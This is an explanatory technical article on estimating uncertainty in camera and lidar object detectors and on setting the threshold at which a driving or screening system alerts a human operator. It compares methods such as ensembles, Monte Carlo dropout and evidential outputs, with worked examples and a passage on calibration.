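# Uncertainty estimation in object detectors and when a system should alert a human operator

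## What does an object detector report, and what can it be uncertain about?

An object detector is a learned model that finds and names things in data from a camera or from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It outputs a list of boxes. Each box surrounds one supposed object and has a class label, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Researchers build detectors for automated driving, smoke detection and Pap smear screening, among other uses.

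Object detectors sometimes miss objects, draw boxes where there is no object, or give real objects the wrong label. Where such a mistake could hurt someone, engineers often keep a human operator available, and the system needs a rule for when to alert them. Usually, it alerts the operator when a measure of the uncertainty in the detector's output exceeds a limit called the alert threshold.

### From an image to a list of boxes

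YOLO26, a detector that Ultralytics released in 2026, lays three grids over a 640 × 640 pixel photograph of a street. The grids have cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide, with the smaller cells used to detect smaller objects. That makes 6,400 + 1,600 + 400 = 8,400 cells, and each cell yields one candidate box. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a candidate as four numbers that fix the box and one score for every class. With ten classes, the detector produces 8,400 × 14 = 117,600 numbers for the photograph, most of which concern empty road and sky.

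A car in the picture covers many cells, so the detector produces many candidate boxes for it, and the software has to remove the duplicates. To do that, it needs to measure how much two boxes overlap. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If a copy of a 100-by-100-pixel square is shifted 20 pixels sideways, the two squares share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. With a 50-pixel shift, the IoU is 0.33.

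Non-maximum suppression then removes duplicate boxes. It keeps the box with the highest score and deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds some limit. It repeats this with the highest-scoring box still left, until every box has been kept or deleted.

Choosing the overlap limit means guessing how crowded scenes will be. Two people walking shoulder to shoulder can overlap in the image as much as two boxes around one person, so a fixed limit cannot separate these cases. *Learned Non-Maximum Suppression for 3D Object Detection* (2026) argues that fixed limits ignore crowding and occlusion, and so often delete valid detections or keep false ones. Some designers deliberately set a high limit to keep more boxes. *A Multi-Stage Optimization Pipeline for Bethesda Cell Detection in Pap Smear Cytology* (2026) uses 0.75 because keeping several slightly different boxes raises the odds that one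 of them fits the cell closely. Both squares in the 20-pixel example would be kept at that limit.

YOLO26 can also skip duplicate removal. It has a second output branch, trained to match one candidate to each true object, that outputs at most 300 detections per image. Jocher and colleagues make this branch the default. The dense branch, with its 8,400 candidates, is typically a little more accurate but needs extra processing.

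Three-dimensional detectors, which include most lidar detectors, report more. The format in *Learned Non-Maximum Suppression* has eleven numbers per object: three for the centre of the box, three for its size, one for its heading, two for its velocity over the ground, one for the class and one for the score.

The software also drops every box whose score falls below a confidence cut-off. It can do this before or after duplicate removal with the same result, because only a higher-scoring box can delete a box. Nothing in the detector determines the cut-off's value. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Detection Framework for Enhanced Fire and Smoke Detection* (2025) uses 0.5 and calls that common practice. For traffic cameras, *A Unified Detection Pipeline for Robust Object Detection in Fisheye-Based Traffic Surveillance* (2025) derives 0.571 from the spread of the detector's own scores. The Pap smear pipeline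 uses values as low as 0.1 in crowded parts of the slide.

### Counting right and wrong boxes

Precision and recall measure how a cut-off affects a detector's errors. Precision is the share of the reported boxes that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects that the detector found. Feng, Harakeh and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* that evaluators count a box as right only if its label matches the true object and its IoU with the true box exceeds a chosen limit, often 0.5.

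Suppose the street contains ten objects. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector reports eight boxes, six of them correct, so precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and recall is 6/10 = 0.60. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 adds four boxes, two of them correct, so precision falls to 8/12 ≈ 0.67 and recall rises to 8/10 = 0.80. Lowering the cut-off never removes a correct detection, but it usually adds false ones.

The count also treats a slightly misplaced box the same as a complete miss. If a box has the correct label but sits a bit off the car, with an IoU of 0.45, it counts as a false positive and the car counts as missed, just as if the detector had boxed a shadow and overlooked the car. These failures are very different for someone deciding whether to call a human.

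### Whether, what and where

A detector can be uncertain about whether an object is there, what it is, and where its edges are. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate adjustable parameter for each, controlling the confidence cut-off, the set of candidate labels, and a safety margin around the box. Feng and colleagues use the terms semantic uncertainty for the class and spatial uncertainty for the box.

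The three kinds of uncertainty matter differently depending on the task. An automated car should brake for both a van and a lorry, so confusing the two is nearly harmless, but a half-metre error in the position of either vehicle's near edge can determine whether the car has room to pass. In a Pap smear, by contrast, the label is the diagnosis, and a box that is a few pixels too wide matters little.

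A detector can be uncertain about whether an object is present, what it is, and where it is, but its ordinary output covers these unevenly. In a YOLO-style detector, a single score mixes the first two. A score of 0.4 for "cyclist" may come from a faint smudge that could be nothing, or from a clear figure that could be a cyclist or a man pushing a pram. For location, an ordinary detector outputs four numbers that define a box, and Feng and colleagues point out that these come without any estimate of their error.

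Some detectors do report uncertainty about the box or the label. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a type that outputs a best guess and a variance for each box coordinate, so it might place the left edge of a car at pixel 212, give or take 9. The system of Andéol and colleagues widens the box by a margin and can replace the single label with a set, such as "boat or plane". The next two sections cover where such numbers come from and how far to trust them.

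### Two sources of uncertainty

Whichever of the three is in doubt, the doubt can have two quite different causes.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the input. In thick fog, for example, a camera may record a grey patch that could be a car at 40 metres, a van at 55 metres, or just denser fog. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on estimating both kinds of uncertainty, defines aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for someone who knew perfectly how inputs and answers are related. More photographs of foggy roads would not remove it. Feng and colleagues also give the examples of a distant object that returns only a few lidar points and a camera used while driving at night.

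Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a fixed set of inputs. *JUCAL* notes that measuring additional quantities can reduce it. For example, fog that obscures a camera's view barely affects radar, so a car with both sensors has much less aleatoric uncertainty in fog than a car with only a camera.

If a detector's training images showed articulated lorries only upright, its uncertainty about one lying on its side across a motorway is epistemic, even if the picture is sharp. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more training data of the right kind would reduce it.

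At about 2:30 in the morning on 5 May 2021, a Tesla Model 3 with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on hit an overturned lorry in Fontana, California, killing the driver, Steven Hendrickson. The Wall Street Journal obtained video and partial data and asked experts to review them. One said the kind of thing that goes wrong is that the system "was not trained on the pictures of an overturned double trailer". That is an outsider's inference, and nobody has published a measurement of the network's output for the scene. Tesla says the car warned Hendrickson 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel and had started to brake before the impact.

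In practice the two kinds of uncertainty are mixed. The Fontana scene was both dark and unfamiliar, and fog makes detection harder, especially for a detector that saw little fog in training. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ (a better sensor or a lower speed for poor visibility, more training data for unfamiliar scenes) and because it affects how much a human can help. A person viewing the same foggy image through a remote link can make out little more than the detector can, but a person looking at an overturned lorry sees at once that something huge is blocking the road.

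It would be convenient if epistemic uncertainty always showed up as a low confidence score. It does not, and later sections return to why.

### The cut-off and the alert threshold

The detector's confidence cut-off is easy to confuse with the alert threshold. The cut-off determines which boxes the detector passes on, while the alert threshold, set in the surrounding system, determines when to call a person. A box below the cut-off is discarded without an alert, and an object that never got a box leaves even less evidence that it was missed.

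A detector's confidence cut-off can prevent an uncertainty alert from ever triggering. Suppose a system uses the simplest measure of uncertainty, 1 minus the confidence score, and alerts an operator when any box's uncertainty exceeds 0.7. If the detector discards boxes with confidence below 0.5, no remaining box can have an uncertainty above 0.5, so the alert will never trigger, however bad the perception gets. With a cut-off of 0.1, the same alert threshold works, but the system must then handle many doubtful boxes.

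The direction of the alert threshold also causes confusion, because some papers set it on confidence and call for help when the score falls below it, so that raising the threshold produces more alerts. From here on, the system alerts the operator when uncertainty exceeds the threshold, so a higher threshold means fewer alerts. If four boxes have uncertainties of 0.20, 0.45, 0.75 and 0.85, a threshold of 0.7 flags two and a threshold of 0.8 flags one.

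Sending fewer alerts reduces false alarms, which are alerts when no intervention was needed. It also increases missed alerts, which are perception failures that mattered but did not trigger an alert in time.

### Who answers the alert

How serious a missed alert is depends on what the person was doing at the time. For road vehicles, the engineering body SAE International classifies the person's possible roles in a taxonomy from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation everywhere).

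At Levels 1 and 2, the human is a supervisor. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines supervising as monitoring the system's performance all the time, responding when it does something inappropriate and doing any part of the driving it leaves undone. Drivers using Tesla's current product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), have this role, and Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) stresses that they must stay attentive and ready to intervene. Alerts help supervisors, who must still watch for problems and respond without waiting for one. In principle, the supervisor should catch whatever the alert misses.

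At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person in the driver's seat doesn't have to watch. They only have to be ready to take over after what SAE International calls a request to intervene. SAE compares this readiness to the way people respond to a fire alarm without having monitored it. In its example of how a handover should go, a radar fails and the car issues the request, then keeps driving for several seconds while slowing down so that the person can take over in an orderly way. The alert matters much more at this level because a driver who is legitimately reading a book has little else to go on, apart from faults that anyone in the car would feel, such as a burst tyre.

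A remote assistant works from another location and answers requests from driverless vehicles. In one of SAE International's examples, the only uncertainty is what an object is. A car stops for an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over, and the assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The assistant gives information or advice but does not steer. SAE's taxonomy treats steering from afar as a separate activity, called remote driving.

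Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its assistants respond to requests from the car rather than continuously monitoring any vehicle, and that the car's software can reject their advice. In February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Aurora, which makes self-driving lorries, told US Senator Edward Markey in a letter that its specialists respond to triggers from the lorry and cannot operate it.

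With one assistant for every 43 cars, nobody is watching a particular car unless something has triggered a request. If a detector misreads a scene but its uncertainty stays low, the assistant has no reason to look unless something else triggers a request.

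## How can a detector's uncertainty be estimated?

Most methods either estimate uncertainty from one network's output in a single run or measure how much the outputs vary across several networks or several runs of one network. A single run takes little compute, but repeated runs may be too slow for a car, which typically has to process about 30 images a second. The methods also differ in whether they capture aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty and whether they cover the label, the box or both.

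### The confidence score and its entropy

The simplest estimate is 1 minus the highest class score, which adds no run time because the detector has already computed the score. As Ronan, Wang and Wang (2025) point out in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty for Mobile Robot Object Detection*, the score mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so the estimate can't separate uncertainty caused by fog from uncertainty caused by an unfamiliar object.

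The highest score also ignores the rest of the list. Entropy uses all of it:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of class k, and the sum runs over all classes. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.9 for "car" and 0.1 for "lorry" give an entropy of 0.325, and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.693.

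The entropy formula requires probabilities that add up to 1, and the class scores of most YOLO detectors don't. These detectors pass each class's raw output, called a logit, through a sigmoid function, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1 without regard to the other classes, so one box can score highly as both "dog" and "golden retriever". To calculate entropy, researchers usually pass the logits through a softmax function instead, which makes the results add up to 1.

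Softmax preserves the comparison between classes but discards evidence about whether any object is present. Suppose a strong detection scores 0.90 for "car" and 0.50 for "lorry", and a faint one scores 0.10 and 0.012. Applying softmax to the underlying logits gives both detections probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.1, and so the same entropy of about 0.325. The simple estimate, one minus the highest score, is 0.10 for the strong detection and 0.90 for the faint one.

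### A predicted variance for each box edge

Neither estimate covers the position of the box. To cover it, engineers add outputs to the detector so that it produces a variance σ² for each box coordinate as well as a best guess μ. Nobody can label a training image with the right variance, so the network has to learn it from its own errors. Training assumes that the true position y follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around μ, and it minimises this loss:

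L = (y − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

The first term of the loss shrinks as the predicted variance grows, so a network that outputs a large variance is penalized less for a misplaced edge. The logarithmic term grows with the variance, which keeps the network from outputting a large variance everywhere. If an edge is 4 pixels off, the loss is 8.0 for σ = 1, 1.9 for σ = 4 and 3.0 for σ = 20. The loss is lowest when σ matches the size of the error, so the network learns to output large variances for the kinds of input on which it tends to be wrong.

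Feng and colleagues call this method direct modelling and class it as a way to capture aleatoric uncertainty. It needs only one run per image. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* cites evidence that the predicted variance correlates with occlusion, distance and image quality, as a measure of poor input should.

Adding uncertainty outputs can make the detector worse. In a master's thesis at Heidelberg University, *Uncertainty Estimation for Single Stage Object Detection*, Mielke (2025) added them to YOLOv8n, the smallest version of a widely used detector. At full weight the new loss dominated training, so Mielke cut its weight to 0.1. The detector still had a lower mean average precision (mAP) than the standard version. mAP combines precision and recall over all confidence cut-offs and classes, and a perfect score is 1.

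YOLOv8's existing outputs might also provide an uncertainty estimate. The detector divides the distance to each edge into bins and outputs a probability for each bin, so a wide spread over the bins would indicate uncertainty about the edge's position. Mielke chose separate variance outputs instead because they carry over more easily to other detectors.

A variance learned from training errors may be uninformative for inputs unlike the training data. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites work by Valdenegro-Toro and Mori in which models predicted constant variances for such inputs.

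### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step, so that the network doesn't depend on any one part. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same image through the network T times. Each run drops different parts, so the answers differ slightly. The final probability is the average of the probabilities pₜ from each run, p̄ = (1/T) Σ pₜ, and their spread measures the uncertainty.

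The justification for Monte Carlo dropout comes from Bayesian neural networks, in which each weight (a number learned in training) has a probability distribution instead of a single value. Computing those distributions exactly is infeasible for a large network, so the random runs serve as approximate samples from them. Feng and colleagues therefore count Monte Carlo dropout as a method for estimating epistemic uncertainty. They report that it usually takes 10 to 50 runs, which they consider too slow for critical real-time systems.

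Repeating only part of the network saves time. A YOLO detector has a backbone that extracts features from the image, a neck that combines features of different scales, and a head that turns them into boxes and scores. If dropout acts only in the head, the backbone and neck need to run only once. Hofstätter ran the head 15 times this way in *Increasing Trustworthiness of Edge AI by Adding Uncertainty Estimation to Object Detection* (2025), a TU Wien thesis about detectors for small devices. The detector still ran at only about a third of its normal speed.

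Where the dropout goes also affects the quality of the estimate. Mielke tried dropout in the backbone, neck and head, each at rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Only dropout in the head at 0.3 or more gave epistemic uncertainty as large as that of a full ensemble. With dropout in the neck, epistemic uncertainty hardly changed as the images got worse.

### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, each trained from different random initial weights and with the training images in a different order. Every network processes each new image, and the system averages their results and measures how much they disagree. The networks should agree on inputs similar to their training images, but training doesn't force them to agree on other inputs. Their disagreement is therefore a natural measure of epistemic uncertainty.

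Feng and colleagues report that five networks are usually enough, and that computation and memory grow in proportion to the number. Mielke used 20, because most of the uncertainty measures only began to settle at around 15. YOLOv8n's published speed is about 1 millisecond per image on a data-centre graphics chip and 80 on an ordinary processor. Twenty copies run one after another would need about 20 milliseconds on the graphics chip and 1.6 seconds on the processor, during which a car at motorway speed travels about 50 metres.

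For the label, an ensemble allows a split of total uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the standard formula, which for M networks is:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + MI

The left side is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which represents total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual networks. It represents aleatoric uncertainty, which is high when the input is ambiguous and every network is unsure in the same way. The remaining term is the mutual information (MI), which represents epistemic uncertainty. It is high when the networks make confident but different predictions, which indicates a lack of knowledge.

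Suppose two networks each classify an object as "car" or "lorry". If both give 0.5 and 0.5, total entropy is 0.693, the average entropy of the two networks is also 0.693, and mutual information is 0. If one gives 0.9 for "car" and the other 0.9 for "lorry", the averaged probabilities are still 0.5 and 0.5, so total entropy is still 0.693. But each network has an entropy of only 0.325, so mutual information is 0.368. A system that used only the averaged probabilities could not distinguish these cases.

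*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes mutual information as the amount by which knowing the model's parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label. It adds that the quantity is Bayesian because it only makes sense if the parameters are random. A handful of trained networks roughly approximates this randomness.

Each network outputs its own list of boxes, so the software first has to work out which boxes refer to the same object. Mielke grouped boxes whose IoU was at least 0.5, then took the variance of each corner coordinate within the group. Mielke also discarded any group with boxes from fewer than half the networks. This makes the variances more reliable, but it excludes objects that only a few networks found, which may be the most important ones for an alert.

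### Two indicators for a box

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, summarize the disagreement among an ensemble's networks with two numbers per detection. They use ensembles of PointPillars, a lidar detector, and count only cars. Each detection must combine boxes from at least three networks.

The spatial indicator is 1 minus the average IoU over all pairs of boxes:

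uₛ = 1 − (2 / m(m − 1)) Σ IoU(bₖ, bₗ)

Here m is the number of networks that contributed a box, and m(m − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. The existence indicator is 1 minus the average confidence over all M networks, where a network that contributed no box counts as zero:

uₑ = 1 − (1/M) Σ sₖ

Suppose three of the four networks in an ensemble find a car. Their boxes have pairwise IoUs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and their confidences are also 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The average IoU is 0.8, so the spatial indicator is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The confidences add up to 2.4, and dividing by four gives 0.6, so the existence indicator is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Dividing by three instead would lower the existence indicator to 0.2, because it would ignore the network that missed the car.

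The existence indicator measures low average confidence rather than disagreement. Four networks that all give 0.6 also produce an indicator of 0.4, despite agreeing perfectly. The indicator is therefore closer to an average of the ordinary score than to mutual information. The spatial indicator does measure disagreement, and because it uses IoU, it accounts for object size. The 100-pixel squares in the earlier example, shifted by 20 pixels, had an IoU of 0.67, but 400-pixel squares with the same shift have an IoU of 0.90. A variance in pixels would be the same for both pairs.

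Neither indicator helps if all the networks make the same mistake. If four networks confidently put a box in the same wrong place, both indicators are low. Patel and Jung use the indicators to reject doubtful detections. A later section covers their test of whether a threshold on the indicators still works when conditions change.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network tries to get an ensemble's information from a single run. It outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over all possible lists of class probabilities, whereas an ordinary classifier outputs just one list. A narrow distribution means the network has strong evidence for one list, and a wide one means many lists remain plausible.

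Hofstätter's version adds one output to the detector, an amount of evidence λ for each box, and doesn't change the ordinary scores c. The parameter for each class is αₖ = λcₖ + 1. The uncertainty is u = K/S, where K is the number of classes and S is the sum of the parameters. With ten classes and scores that add up to 1, evidence of 90 gives S = 100 and u = 0.1, and evidence of 10 gives S = 20 and u = 0.5. With no evidence, u = 1.

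This estimate depends heavily on the ordinary confidence score because the formula multiplies the evidence by the scores. The faint detection from the softmax example had scores of 0.10 and 0.012. With the same evidence of 90, its uncertainty would be 0.5 instead of 0.1.

In principle, a Dirichlet distribution yields both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. K/S measures a lack of evidence, so it represents epistemic uncertainty. The drawback is that evidential networks are very sensitive to the network design, training procedure and dataset, according to a survey cited by Hofstätter.

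### Distance from the training data

A network converts each object into a list of numbers called features before assigning it a label. Objects of the same class tend to form clusters in feature space. An unfamiliar object should fall far from every cluster, so its distance from the nearest one can serve as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Engineers run the training objects through the finished detector, store their features and locate each class's cluster. In use, the system compares each new object with the clusters. One common measure of similarity is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance to a cluster's centre and ℓ sets the scale. It is 1 at the centre, 0.61 at a distance of ℓ and 0.01 at 3ℓ. The detector runs only once, and the comparison adds little computation.

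Miller and colleagues' GMM-Det fits Gaussian distributions to clusters of logits. It aims to stop detectors from giving familiar labels to objects of unknown classes. Hofstätter calls it promising but did not test it, because that thesis used only known classes. The method depends on the network separating unfamiliar objects from familiar ones, which training for classification does not specifically encourage.

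### A second model that predicts errors

All the methods so far derive uncertainty from the detector itself. *MetaDetect* (Schubert, Kahl and Rottmann, 2020) leaves the trained detector unchanged and trains a separate, smaller model to predict its mistakes. This second model learns from labelled images how a set of simple measurements, computed for every box, relates to the detector's successes and failures. Its outputs include the probability that the box is right and an estimate of the box's IoU with the true object. The IoU estimate makes MetaDetect one of the few methods that address position directly.

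The approach works with any detector without retraining it, and processing a short row of numbers for each box takes little time. It doesn't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, since it only learns how often boxes of a certain kind turn out wrong. It also needs labelled examples of failure and may miss kinds of failure that those examples don't include.

Ronan, Wang and Wang estimate uncertainty from the image instead of the boxes, which allows a warning before the detector has run. They drove a small robot car along a two-metre track towards a stop sign while varying the lighting, background and speed. They then trained a model to predict how much confidence the detector would lose compared with ideal conditions, using brightness, contrast, the amount of edge detail and the robot's speed. Its typical error was 0.045, about 17 percent lower than the 0.054 from always guessing the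 average loss. The gain is modest and comes from tests with one object in one room, but the measurements need very little computation.

### How the methods compare in tests

Hofstätter's thesis compares the accuracy and speed of four versions of YOLO11n, a small detector from 2024. The versions use the plain score, three heads on a shared backbone and neck (a form of ensemble that takes less computation than several full detectors), Monte Carlo dropout with 15 runs, and the evidential output. The thesis starts from a detector already trained on everyday photographs and retrains the head on street scenes in mostly clear weather from either Cityscapes or KITTI. It then tests on four other collections of driving images, two of them with artificial fog or rain.

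The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct box has lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over the four test sets, except for speed, which Hofstätter measured on an ordinary processor with the rain images.

| Version in Hofstätter's test | mAP (trained on Cityscapes) | AUROC (trained on Cityscapes) | AUROC (trained on KITTI) | Images per second |
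|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 0.278 | 0.901 | 0.898 | 21.0 |
| Three heads | 0.264 | 0.827 | 0.794 | 16.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.273 | 0.824 | 0.800 | 6.8 |
| Evidential output | 0.278 | 0.897 | 0.891 | 19.0 |

The method that needed no extra computation did best, and the evidential output came close behind. On a data-centre graphics chip, the speeds were 715, 518, 213 and 718 images a second, in the same order, so Monte Carlo dropout was again the slowest.

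Even the plain score, which performed best, was far from reliable. When the threshold was set to accept 95 percent of the correct boxes, the plain score also accepted 51 percent of the wrong ones, and the three heads accepted 74 percent.

The comparison is weaker evidence against ensembles than it seems. The plain version uses 1 minus the sigmoid score, while the ensemble and dropout versions use softmax entropy, so the formulas differ as well as the methods. Softmax entropy ignores the evidence about whether an object is there, and many wrong boxes contain no object, which could explain part of the gap. Hofstätter reports no run in which the three heads use 1 minus their averaged score, which would show how much of the gap comes from the formula. The evidential version, which does depend on the sigmoid scores, almost matched the plain one.

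The heads also shared all the layers before them, so their predictions could differ less than those of separate networks. The test images showed familiar kinds of object in new conditions. Hofstätter acknowledges that such a test may favour methods that capture aleatoric uncertainty, and that tests with unknown objects could show more benefit from epistemic estimates.

Mielke's thesis compares full ensembles, using 20 separately trained YOLOv8n networks, with Monte Carlo dropout at 20 runs. The test images come from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and Mielke degraded them in five steps with brightness, noise, motion blur or pixelation. The thesis tests whether the uncertainty estimates rose as the images got worse. This is a weaker test than Hofstätter's, because an estimate can rise with image damage and still fail to identify incorrect boxes.

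As brightness increased, the ensemble's four uncertainty measures (aleatoric and epistemic, each for label and box) rose by roughly 7 to 10 percent. As noise increased, three of them rose by about 45 percent, while the epistemic uncertainty of the boxes rose until the third step and then fell. Dropout gave higher aleatoric uncertainty than the ensemble and lower epistemic uncertainty, except at high dropout rates in the head. Dropout's estimates also became erratic once the detector found few objects.

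Mielke attributes the drop in uncertainty under noise to survivorship bias, because only large, easy objects were still detected. A single detector of the same design found 4.88 objects per image on clean images but only 0.08 at the worst noise level, where the average diameter of the boxes had almost doubled. An alert based on the average uncertainty of the reported boxes could therefore become less likely to trigger as the detector misses more objects.

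Hammam (2026) reports more favourable results for evidential methods in *Uncertainty Modelling and Out-of-Domain Identification for Object Detection in Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Hammam combines a Dirichlet output with a module that adds controlled randomness inside the network, and designed the method to add no computation when the system runs. The system uses one forward-facing camera and labels pixels and object outlines instead of drawing boxes. Hammam reports fewer overconfident mistakes, successful identification of objects from outside the training data, and better segmentation than the baseline models. These results don't contradict Hofstätter's, since Hammam tested unknown objects and Hofstätter only familiar ones, but they don't carry over directly to a box detector.

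### Transformer detectors

The networks in these comparisons are convolutional and build up their representation of an image from local patterns. Many recent detectors use transformers, which relate every part of the image to every other part. The best-known family began with the Detection Transformer (DETR), which starts from a fixed set of learned vectors called object queries. A part of the network, the decoder, turns each query into one candidate object.

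*GroupEnsemble* (2026) points out that in these detectors, too, the confidence scores do not measure uncertainty about position. Full ensembles estimate that uncertainty well but need too much memory. *GroupEnsemble* instead feeds several groups of queries into the same decoder at once. A mask prevents the groups from exchanging information, so each one produces its own complete set of detections, and their disagreement gives the uncertainty. Since the decoder handles queries in parallel, this takes a single run. All the groups share one network, though, so an error in the shared part affects all of them.

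Chen, Yu and Cheng (2025), in *An Uncertainty-aware DETR Enhancement Framework for Object Detection*, estimate uncertainty with a single network. They model the uncertainty of the box during training, use it to filter out high-risk information, and compute confidence intervals for the box's position. Their method improved the accuracy of several DETR-type detectors on COCO and also performed well at detecting white blood cells in microscope images. These results don't show whether an operator could use the intervals to decide when to step in.

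### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty call for different responses, but several papers argue that the usual formulas fail to separate them.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested a range of methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The aleatoric and epistemic estimates were so strongly correlated that one was high almost exactly when the other was. *Position* reviews further evidence, in which the two kinds of estimate were about equally good at spotting inputs from outside the training data, which is supposed to be an epistemic task, and at predicting where human labellers disagree, which is supposed to be an aleatoric task. It concludes that an exact split between the two is impossible.

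A plausible reason is that the aleatoric part of the entropy formula is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, and each network estimates an image's ambiguity from what it learned in training. A network trained without any images of overturned lorries can't reliably estimate how ambiguous a picture of one is. It may spread its probabilities over several classes, and the formula will then count uncertainty caused by missing training data as ambiguity in the image.

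Mielke's results support the same conclusion. Dropout and the ensemble gave different amounts of aleatoric uncertainty for the same degraded images. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the inputs, so it shouldn't depend on how the network was trained. Mielke suspects that the dropout networks learned less well in the same training time. If so, part of the uncertainty measured as aleatoric was epistemic.

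Mutual information is also an imperfect measure because it is not at its maximum under complete ignorance, a finding cited in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026). A very large ensemble represents complete ignorance if its probabilities for "car" are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its total entropy is 0.693 and the average entropy of its networks is 0.5, so mutual information is 0.193. That is about half the 0.368 of the two networks that confidently contradicted each other.

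The same paper describes an alternative that uses variance instead of entropy, one class at a time. The aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p) over the networks, and the epistemic part is the variance of p between them. For the two contradicting networks, with 0.9 and 0.1 for "car", these are 0.09 and 0.16, for a total of 0.25. This method relies on the same networks, so it can still count ignorance as ambiguity.

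One defence of the distinction is that part of the correlation is real. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* itself compared the models' epistemic uncertainty with disagreement among human labellers and found that the two were somewhat correlated on ImageNet. Photographs that confuse people are often also hard to learn from, so even a perfect method would produce correlated estimates there.

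Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can also be measured in different ways, instead of by splitting one total. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) does this for object detection and tracking, using the network's internal features. The correlation between its two estimates was 0.048 on one test video with 2,878 detections, and below 0.1 for every combination of dataset and detector. Higher aleatoric uncertainty went with lower IoU, with correlations between about −0.3 and −0.7. Average epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.57 for the smallest YOLOv8 to 0.24 for the largest, while aleatoric uncertainty depended mostly on the dataset.

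This is the best evidence that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be separated in actual detectors, but a low correlation shows only that the two estimates differ, as two random numbers would. The link to IoU and the trend with model size make the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" more believable. A more direct test of the epistemic estimate would be to add relevant training data and check that this estimate falls while the aleatoric one does not change.

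The dispute matters less for deciding whether to alert an operator than for deciding what to do next. If a box is likely to be wrong, an alert may be justified whatever the cause, so total uncertainty is enough. A system that needs to respond differently to fog and to strange objects can measure fog more directly, from image brightness and contrast or from a second type of sensor, instead of inferring it from the entropy of a detector that may never have been trained on images of fog.

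## Do the reported confidences match how often the detector is right?

In Hofstätter's tests, the plain confidence score separated right boxes from wrong ones better than more elaborate estimates did, but that doesn't show whether the detector is calibrated. When a detector is calibrated, about 80 percent of the boxes it scores at 0.8 are right, about 30 percent of those it scores at 0.3 are right, and so on for every other score.

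Calibration describes groups of boxes, because a single box is either right or wrong. As Lane (2025) explains in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, ten predictions with a confidence of 0.7 are perfectly calibrated if seven are right, even though each one is off by 0.3 or 0.7.

Whether a detection counts as right also depends on the IoU required. Suppose 100 boxes have a score of 0.8. If 80 of them reach an IoU of 0.5 with a true object and only 60 reach 0.75, then for these boxes the detector is calibrated at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and overconfident by 0.2 at 0.75.

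### A reliability table

To check calibration, engineers run the detector on labelled images that it did not see in training and mark each box right or wrong. They then sort the boxes into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its precision. Here is an invented example with 100 boxes and an IoU limit of 0.5:

| Score | Boxes | Average score | Right boxes | Precision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
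| 0.3 to 0.5 | 50 | 0.40 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.65 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 20 | 0.90 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The detector is overconfident in every bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the boxes:

ECE = 0.50 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.105

*Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) introduced the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), which bins detected boxes and uses precision in place of accuracy.

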